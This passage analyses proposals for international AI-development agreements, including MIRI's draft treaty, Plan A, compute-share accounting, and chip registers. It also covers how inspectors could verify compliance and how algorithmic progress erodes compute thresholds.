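They would not scrap existing models, however. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them, so no government could recall them all. Companies could keep running and selling these models, whereas the 2023 treaty would have banned their use. The separate post-training limit would stop developers from using them as a head start. Without it, a company could take a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and use almost another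 10^24 to improve it. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement would count as post-training, whatever the developer calls it.

The approach in MIRI's draft agreement depends on existing models being safe to use. The draft has no equivalent of Aguirre's speed limit, and its drafters judged in August 2025 that running the models then available would do little to advance superintelligence. If a government signed after developers had trained something more dangerous, inspectors would need to know what a model was being used for, as well as whether the chips were training it. Scher and colleagues think that would be harder and perhaps impossible, which is their main reason for rejecting a pause that waits for evidence of danger.

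### What MIRI's draft does about chip production

Unlike Keep the Future Human, MIRI's draft agreement provides for an optional limit on chip production. Under Article VI, the Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The limits would allow for the replacement of ageing chips and "modest expansion", while preventing a stockpile that would let a state quickly break out of the agreement. The article gives no number. Because the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could block a limit. No article caps the number of chips a member may own.

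The compulsory parts of Article VI deal with tracking. Inspectors would follow chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but every sale would be tracked. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consent, because a factory can supply a state for many years, while AI chips typically last only a few. Exports of chips or equipment to non-members would normally be refused.

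Scher and colleagues considered ending chip production or destroying existing chips, which they acknowledge could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. They thought the loss of useful AI was not justified when inspectors could monitor the chips instead. A member that withdrew from the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its registered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, though a state leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply.

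### Limits on research

The draft restricts research because better training methods would otherwise let a model below the ceiling match one above it. The restrictions cover methods that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and methods for spreading a run across many small sites. They also cover better AI chips and better ways to make them, since fewer, more efficient chips are easier to hide. The technical body would class each line of work as either controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring, or banned. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

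The boundary would be hard to draw because a training method developed for a weather model may work just as well on a language model, and researchers often can't tell in advance. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and hope to keep them narrow, but concede that they may have to be fairly broad within AI.

To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. That estimate is more reassuring about a large secret project than about a handful of people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers, a case the drafters raise themselves. Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's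 weak points, and added that tracking people would be much less useful once AI systems did most of the research.

American law is another obstacle. Since 1946, the United States has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether this violates the First Amendment. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing a faster training method would be at least as open to challenge, since the method would have many harmless uses.

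### Costs and the concentration of power

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan the world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Scher told his audience that the market for the chemicals banned by the Montreal Protocol was about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion. This compares annual sales with a company's market value, which exaggerates the gap, but the industry with reason to resist is clearly much larger this time.

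The drafters answer that governments accept large costs to prevent much smaller risks, and that existing and specialised AI would remain available. This argument is strong at their 10% figure for the chance of extinction, but a reader who puts the chance at one in 100,000 would need other reasons to accept a halt of decades. The drafters suggest some, including mass unemployment, misuse and war. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues also cite a statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement on its safety and strong public support. The statement did not commit its signatories to a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP or a ban on research.

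MIRI's draft agreement concedes that a government could abuse a system that concentrates chips in known places and tracks researchers. But it argues that without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a far greater concentration of power. It suggests narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards.

The comparison is fair for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. It does not help a researcher whose own government uses the monitoring for other purposes during a halt that lasts decades. It also does not address the objection that other countries would be bound by rules that two governments control. Under the draft, amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees, so the United States and China could rewrite the treaty for everyone. The drafters wanted few decision-makers so that the agreement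 could change as fast as the technology. They expect to add other powerful states to the council, each of which would also have a veto.

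## AI 2040 and limits on the share of chips used for AI research

MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research by subject, which leaves officials to judge which ideas are too dangerous to pursue. A newer approach limits the computing power that researchers can use. In its simplest form, a company may own as many chips as it can buy, but may spend only a set share of the chips' computing time on making AI more capable.

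The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends a deal, called Plan A, in which the United States and China stop training new models and later resume under mutual observation. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published in November by two of the plan's six authors, describes how a company could measure and publish the way it divides its compute.

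### What a threshold for each run leaves out

A company with 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. ControlAI's plan would require a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP, but this company could spend the whole year's compute on 140 runs of 9 × 10^24 FLOP without needing a licence. Its researchers would learn from each run which changes to keep, and could use them in a later, larger model. Even Aguirre's broad method of counting compute would not include those runs in the larger model's total.

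Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem, because generating the model's attempts at a task is the same kind of computation as answering a customer. A threshold that includes post-training can cover this work, but only when a single model's total compute exceeds the threshold.

Research done by AI systems is even harder to cover with a compute threshold, because an AI agent that writes code and analyses experiments is running an existing model, and no law yet counts that computation. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that AI systems were already writing huge amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI, though neither had fully automated its research. He considers full automation dangerous and a power grab by whichever company achieves it first.

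A limit on total research compute covers all three kinds of work because it counts chip-hours whatever the size of the job, but it does not cap any single run. If the same company could use 20% of its chips for research, it could use that whole share to train one model and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days. A company with ten times as many chips would need about two weeks. A government worried about one very large model would still want a limit on the size of each run.

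### What Plan A asks of the United States and China

Plan A is written as a story about the next 14 years. It assumes that governments follow its recommendations and then tries to predict the consequences, a method its authors call "scenario scrutiny". They argue that many AI policies turn out not to work when someone writes down in detail how they would succeed. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 with the deal, and would have arrived in 2030 without it. In *AI 2040*, the post announcing the plan, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it "the least bad plan we currently know of".

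The Japanese technology site ITmedia describes the sequence of events in *Avoiding AI Catastrophe Requires a US-China Agreement*. The two countries agree in 2029 to pause the development of new models, while companies go on running existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium. From 2030 to 2035 its members use steadily stronger AI, up to the level of the best human experts. They hold that limit until 2039, while researchers work out how to train honest AI and check that they have succeeded, and then loosen it.

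During the pause, effectively none of the compute may go to training new models. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, each country would declare its computing infrastructure, and the parties would probably rely on "inference-only verification", meaning checks that chips are running finished models and not training new ones.

When training resumes, the countries would move to what the plan calls total research transparency. A supporter's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *total research transparency would be nice*, describes this as the main mechanism for deciding what to regulate. Frontier companies would publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Kokotajlo told Axios in *First look* that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights". Outsiders could then look for dangerous research, and dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders.

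Publication on that scale would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous, because far more companies would be near the frontier, all with the same methods and with more chips than in 2029. AI 2040 accepts this risk to avoid the alternative, in which a handful of people control the first superintelligence.

### How Plan A would count and check chips

Investigators would find chips already in use by following customer records from Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and others. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed to the plan, reports the group's estimate that this would locate 98.5% of the chips. The two governments would then move them to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other side's auditors could visit.

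The missing 1.5% amounts to 150,000 of every 10 million H100-equivalents in existence, enough to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 19 days. These chips matter more during the pause, when nobody else is advancing. A cheater then gains ground every month, and hardlyworking1 notes that the risk grows with the length of the pause. Once training resumes, a secret project would be competing with open projects that have many times its compute.

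Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists the permanent rules. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts, such as the size of their runs, and would have to be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed. The chips would eventually carry software that lets either government halt them at any time. The plan's term for the resulting stand-off is "mutually assured compute destruction", since either side could respond to cheating by disabling the other's chips.

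Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, wrote in December in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the tools were not ready to deploy. He thinks a treaty signed now would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites until the tools allowed the centres to reopen. The 2029 date in the story leaves time to build the tools. But AI 2040 calls for a similar deal soon, because it is unclear how much time is left. An early deal would cost the industry much more.

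### Keeping accounts of compute

Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, each company would log all its computing in GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour). It would convert different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publish the conversion rates.

Each entry would record the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research would also include the code and data, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs the work launched, so an auditor could trace a chain of automated experiments back to its start. Entries for customer use would show whether the company later trained on the results.

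Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the entries. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it makes AI more capable to any degree, even if it also makes AI safer. Their illustration of a company under no limit looks like this:

| Use | Share of compute | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | Experiments, preparing data, training, and internal use of models to help with these |
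| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | Answers the company trains on, directly or after rewording |
| Other customer use | 19% | Chat products, coding tools, access for other businesses |
| Safeguards | 4% | Systems that watch for misuse |
| Other research | 4% | Work with minimal effect on capabilities |
| Idle | 7% | Spares, downtime, new equipment not yet in use |

The first two rows make up 66%. In the companion example, where a limit is in force, capabilities research takes 20% and customers get 51%. The company still uses nearly all its chips and can sell about two and a half times as much computing as before. If there are enough customers to buy it, the limit should cost the company less than an order to switch the chips off.

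A fixed limit on the share of chips used for research becomes weaker as a company grows. Once the company had 3.3 times as many chips, 20% of them would provide as much research compute as 66% did at the start. If its fleet doubled every year, that would take about 21 months, and research compute would then keep growing as fast as it would have without the rule. To keep slowing research, the authority would have to lower the share repeatedly or also limit the total number of chips.

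Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish their figures every two weeks, with an account of the method, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 projects classed as non-capabilities work, drawn at random with larger projects more likely to come up. If a company had wrongly put a project in that class and it used 10% of the compute there, it would appear in a given disclosure with a probability of:

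1 − 0.9^30 = 96%

A project using 1% has a 26% chance of coming up in a single disclosure, but would almost certainly come up over a year of disclosures. Readers would still have to recognise from its description that it was in the wrong class.

A third-party auditor would check the disclosure. The first versions could go into the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of large developers. Dean and Larsen want to move them quickly into documents where false statements carry real liability, such as a company's financial reports. They expect chief executives and boards would then start checking their own staff, for fear of signing something untrue.

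### The 6% error

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic log and audit are robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies a strong motive to evade it. They argue that additional audit measures could reduce the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is a forecast, not a measurement from a working audit.

If the 6% error is a share of all the company's compute, a reported 20% could be 26%, nearly a third more research than the rule allows. An audit that accurate could easily tell the two example companies apart, but it could not enforce a distinction between 20% and 25%. The error also covers more chips at larger companies. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, 6% is 6,000 chips, which would need 16 months to reach 10^26 FLOP. For an owner of a million, it is 60,000 chips, which would need less than seven weeks.

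Any such estimate assumes that auditors can see all the computing a company uses and can agree what each job was for. Two of the weaknesses that most worry Dean and Larsen are compute missing from the company's own records and capabilities work labeled as something else. Either can happen without anyone deciding to lie, because teams under a limit will tend to describe their work in whatever way exempts it. Dean and Larsen also list deception by executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about.

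### Telling research from other work

An inspector enforcing a threshold for single runs needs to know how much compute went into a model. A share limit also requires the inspector to know why the company did the work. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no crisp definition of capabilities research, but they say the exact wording matters little so long as nothing outside the category can greatly improve capabilities. That test is sensible, but it widens the category. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is good for safety and also makes the model more useful, so it would count against the 20%. Safety teams would then compete with the rest of the company for the remaining compute.

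A complete stop is easier to check than a quota, because auditors would only have to detect training, without measuring it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives four options for the United States alone. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government might enforce by making companies use all their compute for inference. Auditors would still need to know who was using the models, because an AI agent doing research is also inference.

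*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a narrower measure that would apply only after automated research crossed a threshold of severe risk. Companies would then have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer automation, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would spare more of the harmless work than a limit on all capabilities research, but auditors would have to separate risky research from the rest, which is harder than separating research from customer service. The think tank is unsure whether slowing AI is worth the downsides, and worries that governments would do it badly.

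The records are also sensitive, because a full log shows what a company is trying, which experiments it repeats and how many customers it has. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares this with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Inspections could reassure each side but also give the other a chance to spy, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. The article argues that closer checking of AI would expose more secrets, while protecting those secrets would leave more doubt about cheating.

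Total research transparency avoids part of this dilemma, because little is left to steal once companies must publish their methods. Customers' data and military work would remain secret, and the leading companies would have to give up an advantage that cost them a great deal. Dean and Larsen propose less disclosure. The public would see percentages and a sample of projects, the auditor would see the records, and the log would hold no transcripts for customers whose terms forbid keeping them.

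### The lead over China and the bargain

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead over China but probably not eliminate it, contrary to many American critics' fear that a slowdown would hand China the lead. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and they are short of chips. Each step up in ability also takes a multiple of the compute used for the last, so giving up a large share of compute slows progress less than one might expect.

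That last point should also concern supporters of a limit, because the slowdown could be as small as the loss of the lead. If each step took ten times as much compute as the one before, cutting research from 66% to 20% of a company's chips would set it back by about half a step.

Friedman's objection to Plan A, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is about bargaining. He accepts that both countries might fear losing control of AI, but says that a common danger does not settle who keeps the lead, who inspects military sites or who sets the limits on AI capabilities. He also argues that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. This is a fair criticism of the story as evidence. *AI 2040* does say that it is a recommendation, not a forecast, but it examines the hardest step least. Semafor's *View*, which likes the plan's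 optimism about economic growth, says it reads "a bit like a fairy tale".

Kokotajlo replies that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. He told Lawfare, though, that he possibly regrets having almost nothing important happen in the story before the deal with China, since he now thinks a deal is more likely once the United States has started a good version of the rules at home. Dean and Larsen's disclosures could come before a deal, because one government could require them without a treaty.

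Other critics called the chip rules Orwellian. Astral Codex Ten answers that they resemble American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections, and guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. The comparison works for the register and the inspections, but pharmacies don't have to accept anything like the switch that would let a foreign government turn off a country's data centres.

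## How a chip register would be built and checked

Plan A, ControlAI's compute licence and MIRI's draft agreement all depend on a reliable list of the world's AI chips, and no government has one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in some detail how inspectors could make and check such a list. They had the United States and China in mind, and assumed that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars to avoid detection.

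As a backstop to licensing, a register does two jobs. It shows where a large run could take place, so that inspectors know which buildings to watch. It also reveals missing chips, by subtraction:

missing chips = chips made − chips scrapped − chips found at declared sites

A list of large sites is nearly enough to check known data centres, but finding hidden ones requires a count of every chip that qualifies. Suppose factories have made a million H100s, owners have scrapped 20,000 and inspectors have found 970,000. The remaining 10,000 could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days at 40% utilisation, and inspectors can't tell a counting error of that size from a hidden data centre.

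### Which chips and which sites

Most of the world's chips would stay off the register. Scher and Thiergart would use the definition in American export controls, which depends on a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether its maker markets it for data centres. That definition excludes most ordinary processors and home graphics cards. Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield cites an estimate in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the most advanced AI chips are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

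The definition would need regular revision. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten consider only specialised AI chips, but they expect that better methods of training over slow connections will make consumer hardware more useful for large runs.

Choosing the smallest holding that an owner must declare is harder. ControlAI would set the threshold at about 100 H100s, and MIRI's drafters would set it at just over 16. The argument for such low thresholds is again that a cheat could combine many undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart think a government could afford to split a 100,000-chip run among 20 sites, even at 30% extra cost, and a register of sites with more than 10,000 chips would list none of them.

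Scher and Thiergart also suggest registering some data centres that contain no AI chips, because their owners could install chips later. One possible cut-off is an electricity supply of one megawatt, enough for roughly 1,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres are at least that large, so this rule alone could multiply the inspectors' work.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

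The factory is the easiest place to register a chip. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, and parts of the supply chain are even more concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and that three firms make the fast memory these chips need. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and again after testing, packaging and installation. The memory makers' sales would provide a second count, because if a factory under-reported its output, those sales would exceed what the reported chips needed.

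Each chip also needs an identity that nobody can copy, unlike a printed serial number, which someone could put on another chip. Scher and Thiergart would use either a secret key, as in Aguirre's plan, or tiny manufacturing variations unique to each chip. But they doubt that the keys in existing chips would stay secret if a state tried to extract them in its own laboratory.

Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, the register would record each chip's location, type and serial number, along with the equipment that links it to other chips. Every sale or move would then need a new entry. Members would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. For a move abroad, the sending and receiving countries would both agree on the route and confirm receipt. Members could destroy chips only under oversight, because an owner could otherwise report chips as scrapped and keep using them.

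Belfield would add a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at every stage. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be held accountable, which would give distributors a strong reason to check their customers.

Chips made before the register existed are the main difficulty. Owners would have to declare them, and inspectors would compare the declarations with sales records and visit the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if tracking from the factory works, governments have to solve this problem only once, when the agreement begins. However, a state that expected an agreement would have a strong incentive to hide some chips beforehand.

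### Checking the entries

An entry can be false because a listed chip has gone or because someone never listed a chip that exists. Inspectors can deal with the first case by taking a random sample. If 1% of the chips at a large site have gone, a check of 300 has this chance of finding at least one gap:

1 − 0.99^300 = 95%

The sample covers only the day of the visit. To stop an owner from moving chips between visits, Scher and Thiergart would put cameras inside the data centre and monitor everything that passed through its gates. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted continuous monitoring at some missile facilities under the START treaty of 1991.

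Electricity use is a cruder check. Scher and Thiergart put the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. Adding 5,000 undeclared chips would raise that by 5%, which inspectors could easily miss at a site that mixes old chips with new ones or AI chips with ordinary servers. MIRI's draft asks members to keep AI chips apart from other computers, which would make this check more useful.

Customs records can expose chips that never reached the register. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade figures can also differ for other reasons, so the gap justifies asking for shipping documents but does not prove smuggling. *Hardware-Level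 Governance of AI Compute* rates trade-data analysis as ready to use now and a register as feasible in the near term.

Undeclared sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites can usually identify a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. One automated classifier they cite detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, but none of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although this would be difficult at the upper end.

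They admit that the figure of 10,000 comes from a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, the threshold the agreement sets matters a great deal. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only 29 days to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24. Under a limit that low, satellites are little help and the agreement depends almost entirely on tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion and would not rely on searches for secret data centres.

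They also rate how feasible each measure is and how long it would take to design and introduce. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year.

| Measure | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting and identifying chips at a site | High | Under 1 year |
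| Inspecting chip factories | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre gates | High | Under 2 years |
| Chip identities that resist forgery | High | 1–3 years |
| Tracking materials and components | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Locating chips by timed signals | High | 2–4 years |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof monitors attached to chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

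Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these ratings, which assume that governments everywhere are as determined as the United States was after the 11 September 2001 attacks. In ordinary politics, a register in under a year is implausible. The table does show that governments could begin with inspectors and paperwork, but most of the measures that would spare them intrusive visits need more development.

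A register also needs legal powers to enforce it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) compares controls on compute to a tax system, in which employers withhold tax before they pay wages and auditors later look for anything that was missed. For chips, the equivalent of withholding is refusing to sell to an unapproved buyer, and a regulator who finds undeclared chips must be able to seize them.

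### How many chips are missing

Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, estimate that the world has 20.2 million AI chips. The unit appears to be H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI described 1 million H100-equivalents as about 5% of its total when it issued a correction in April 2026. It had overstated the total by that amount because it failed to subtract Oracle's chips properly from the "other" category. The error was about as large as the number of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can account for.

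Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips untraced, though they also give a wider range of hundreds of thousands to millions.

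Governments could also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's search of public sources had located sites holding only 15% of the stock, whereas Plan A's investigators hope to find 98.5%. Governments should do far better than Epoch AI, which looked only for the largest sites and could not demand anyone's records, but they would still have a long way to go to reach 98.5%.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, which is close to the low end of the range. An earlier report by CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Sellers' claimed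 stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS considered the stock data patchy and probably unreliable.

These smuggled chips probably overlap with the untraced ones, so adding the two figures would count some chips twice. The 1.12 million chips attributed to China roughly match Epoch AI's figure for chips that China bought legally or made itself, which suggests that most of the smuggled chips are in the "other" category.

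An undeclared 1% of the world's stock would be 202,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, their output over a year would be:

202,000 × 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds = 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP

That is enough for 25 runs of 10^26 FLOP, or one run at two and a half times Aguirre's ceiling. The same method gives between 3.7 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28 FLOP a year for the smuggled chips. These figures are upper limits, because they assume that one operator holds all the chips and can connect them well. The lots that CNAS found averaged 400 to 1,200 chips, so an operator would first have to collect hundreds of such lots.

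For a register to give two years' warning of a 10^26 FLOP training run, an undeclared site could hold no more than about 4,000 H100s, and the unexplained chips in any one state could total no more than that. This is 0.02% of the estimated stock, and no present estimate is nearly that accurate. At a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, the limit rises to 40,000 H100s, or 0.2% of the stock.

The stock is also growing quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If governments began registering every new chip and the stock kept growing at that rate, chips from before the register would make up 40% of total computing power after one year and about 6% after three. A million missing chips would be a shrinking share of the total, but they could do as much forbidden training as before until they wore out, because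 a FLOP threshold is a fixed amount.

### What a declared chip is doing

Even a perfect register shows only which building a chip is in. An H100 can run a model for customers in the morning and train another in the afternoon. Checking how chips are used requires a second set of measures, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator declares each job, inspectors confirm as many as they can, and the operator then has to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

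To let inspectors confirm a training job, the operator could hand over its code, data and saved copies of the partly trained model. The inspectors would repeat short segments on other chips and see whether they got the same result. This uses far less compute than the original job, but the model and its code are among the operator's most valuable secrets. The inspectors would therefore have to work in a data centre that both sides trusted, which could take from one to six years to build. Each government would need to be sure that nobody along the supply chain had planted a weakness in the chips there.

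Limiting the connections between chips would expose less to inspectors. An operator might group chips in sets of 128, with fast links inside each set and very slow ones outside it. Each set could still answer text questions for customers, but the sets would exchange data too slowly to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors could check the cables with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. The limits would hamper work with images and video, and a new training method that needed less communication between chips could make them ineffective.

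Inspectors could also measure each chip's power use and network traffic, since training and answering questions produce different patterns. A government could disguise the pattern, but doing so would slow the work. Scher and Thiergart would make the disguise harder by letting inspectors first watch a known job and record its pattern. The inspectors would need temporary access to the code, and they might have to live on site with restricted contact with home until the secrets they had seen were out of date.

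In the longer term, a small secure processor could sit beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof case and monitor what passes in and out. It could count the FLOP in a training run without counting any twice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that this design is easier to protect physically, but that anyone who broke the processor would defeat every check that relied on it.

If none of these methods gives enough confidence, inspectors can have the chips switched off and verify that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the reliable last resort. Its drawback is that the owner also loses all permitted uses of the chips.

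### Assurance and secrecy

Each of these checks makes the dilemma of the 1963 test-ban talks worse. The August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, argues that the problem is self-reinforcing. It considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare training runs above a threshold in advance, and a joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with the register. This agreement is about as mild as one could be, since it would not cap anyone's runs.

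The article draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare. The conflict between assurance and secrecy is worst when permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. A missile silo is easy to see and has one purpose, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large cluster is as easy to see as a silo but, like a fermenter, can be used for both permitted and forbidden work. An inspector checking whether a run stayed below the threshold might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its chips and which sites do military work.

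Better analysis helps both inspectors and spies. A series of harmless-looking reports, combined with hiring records and satellite pictures, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A government also has to consider what a rival could learn by using future AI systems to analyze the records it has kept. If the parties limit the data to prevent this, domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining doubt about compliance to demand closer inspection.

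The article proposes what it calls filterability. The monitoring system would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side could verify what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. The article concedes that nobody has shown this can work against a determined state.

Some of the checks described by Scher and Thiergart would limit what inspectors learn about a company's work. A trusted data centre could report only whether a declared job was genuine, and connection limits need no access to code. Belfield suggests that inspectors check only randomly chosen racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment. He recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets, so companies may resist even if governments agree.

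The argument is stronger against checks on use than against the register. Rivals can already see most very large data centres from space, and under START the two superpowers exchanged the locations of their declared strategic arms in a classified agreement. Each government would still learn from a full register how much compute the other had in total and where its smaller and more secret sites were. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities, which would avoid the need for some of the most difficult inspections. But armed forces that want AI for their own work are unlikely to agree.

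### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield would start with the suppliers' existing controls and leave rival states out at first. His Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to states with inadequate safeguards. Members of the agreement would not export large quantities of advanced AI chips to any state that failed to meet the standards of an international AI agency. The agency would check that the state regulated frontier training.

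The suppliers would carry out the agreement in four phases. First, they would give each chip a unique identity and open a register. Second, they would introduce the chain of custody and random audits. Third, they would require security features in the chips. Fourth, they would withhold chips from states outside the agency. Belfield thinks that reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the register.

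Six companies are few enough that the American government could probably persuade or compel all of them to report. But the 3.36 million chips in Epoch AI's "other" category are mostly with smaller or unknown owners, so a register based on the six would often lose track of chips at the first resale unless resellers reported too. It would also miss the chips that China makes for itself, which MIRI's draft would track from the factory.

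Belfield lists smuggling among the drawbacks of his agreement, and accepts that it would encourage importers to build their own chip industries and find ways to train with less compute. In September 2024 he judged diversion to be "relatively small and insignificant". That seems to conflict with Epoch AI's later estimate that smuggled chips might make up a third of China's compute. The estimate strengthens the case for his first two phases, since smuggling on this scale happened without a chain of custody, but it weakens his assumption that suppliers can reliably withhold chips.

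Belfield also expects resentment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not, and large buyers of chips such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could object to a similar division. He answers that China and others already face export controls, and that his plan would at least give them a way to have the controls relaxed. That is a fair reply for states willing to accept the agency's checks, but relaxed controls would matter less to a government that expects to make its own chips within a few years.

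## Whether better algorithms make compute thresholds obsolete

Even a perfect chip register could only help inspectors enforce the threshold in the agreement. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a threshold that separates dangerous models from harmless ones today will gradually stop doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

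If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a fixed threshold that was right at the start is g^t times too high after t years. It is ten times too high after:

t = ln(10) / ln(g) years

Suppose that today only a run of 10^26 FLOP can produce a model capable enough to need a licence, and that better algorithms cut the compute required by a factor of 3 each year. In 2.1 years, a developer could train an equally capable model with 10^25 FLOP, for about $12.5 million instead of $125 million, and would not have to apply for a licence.

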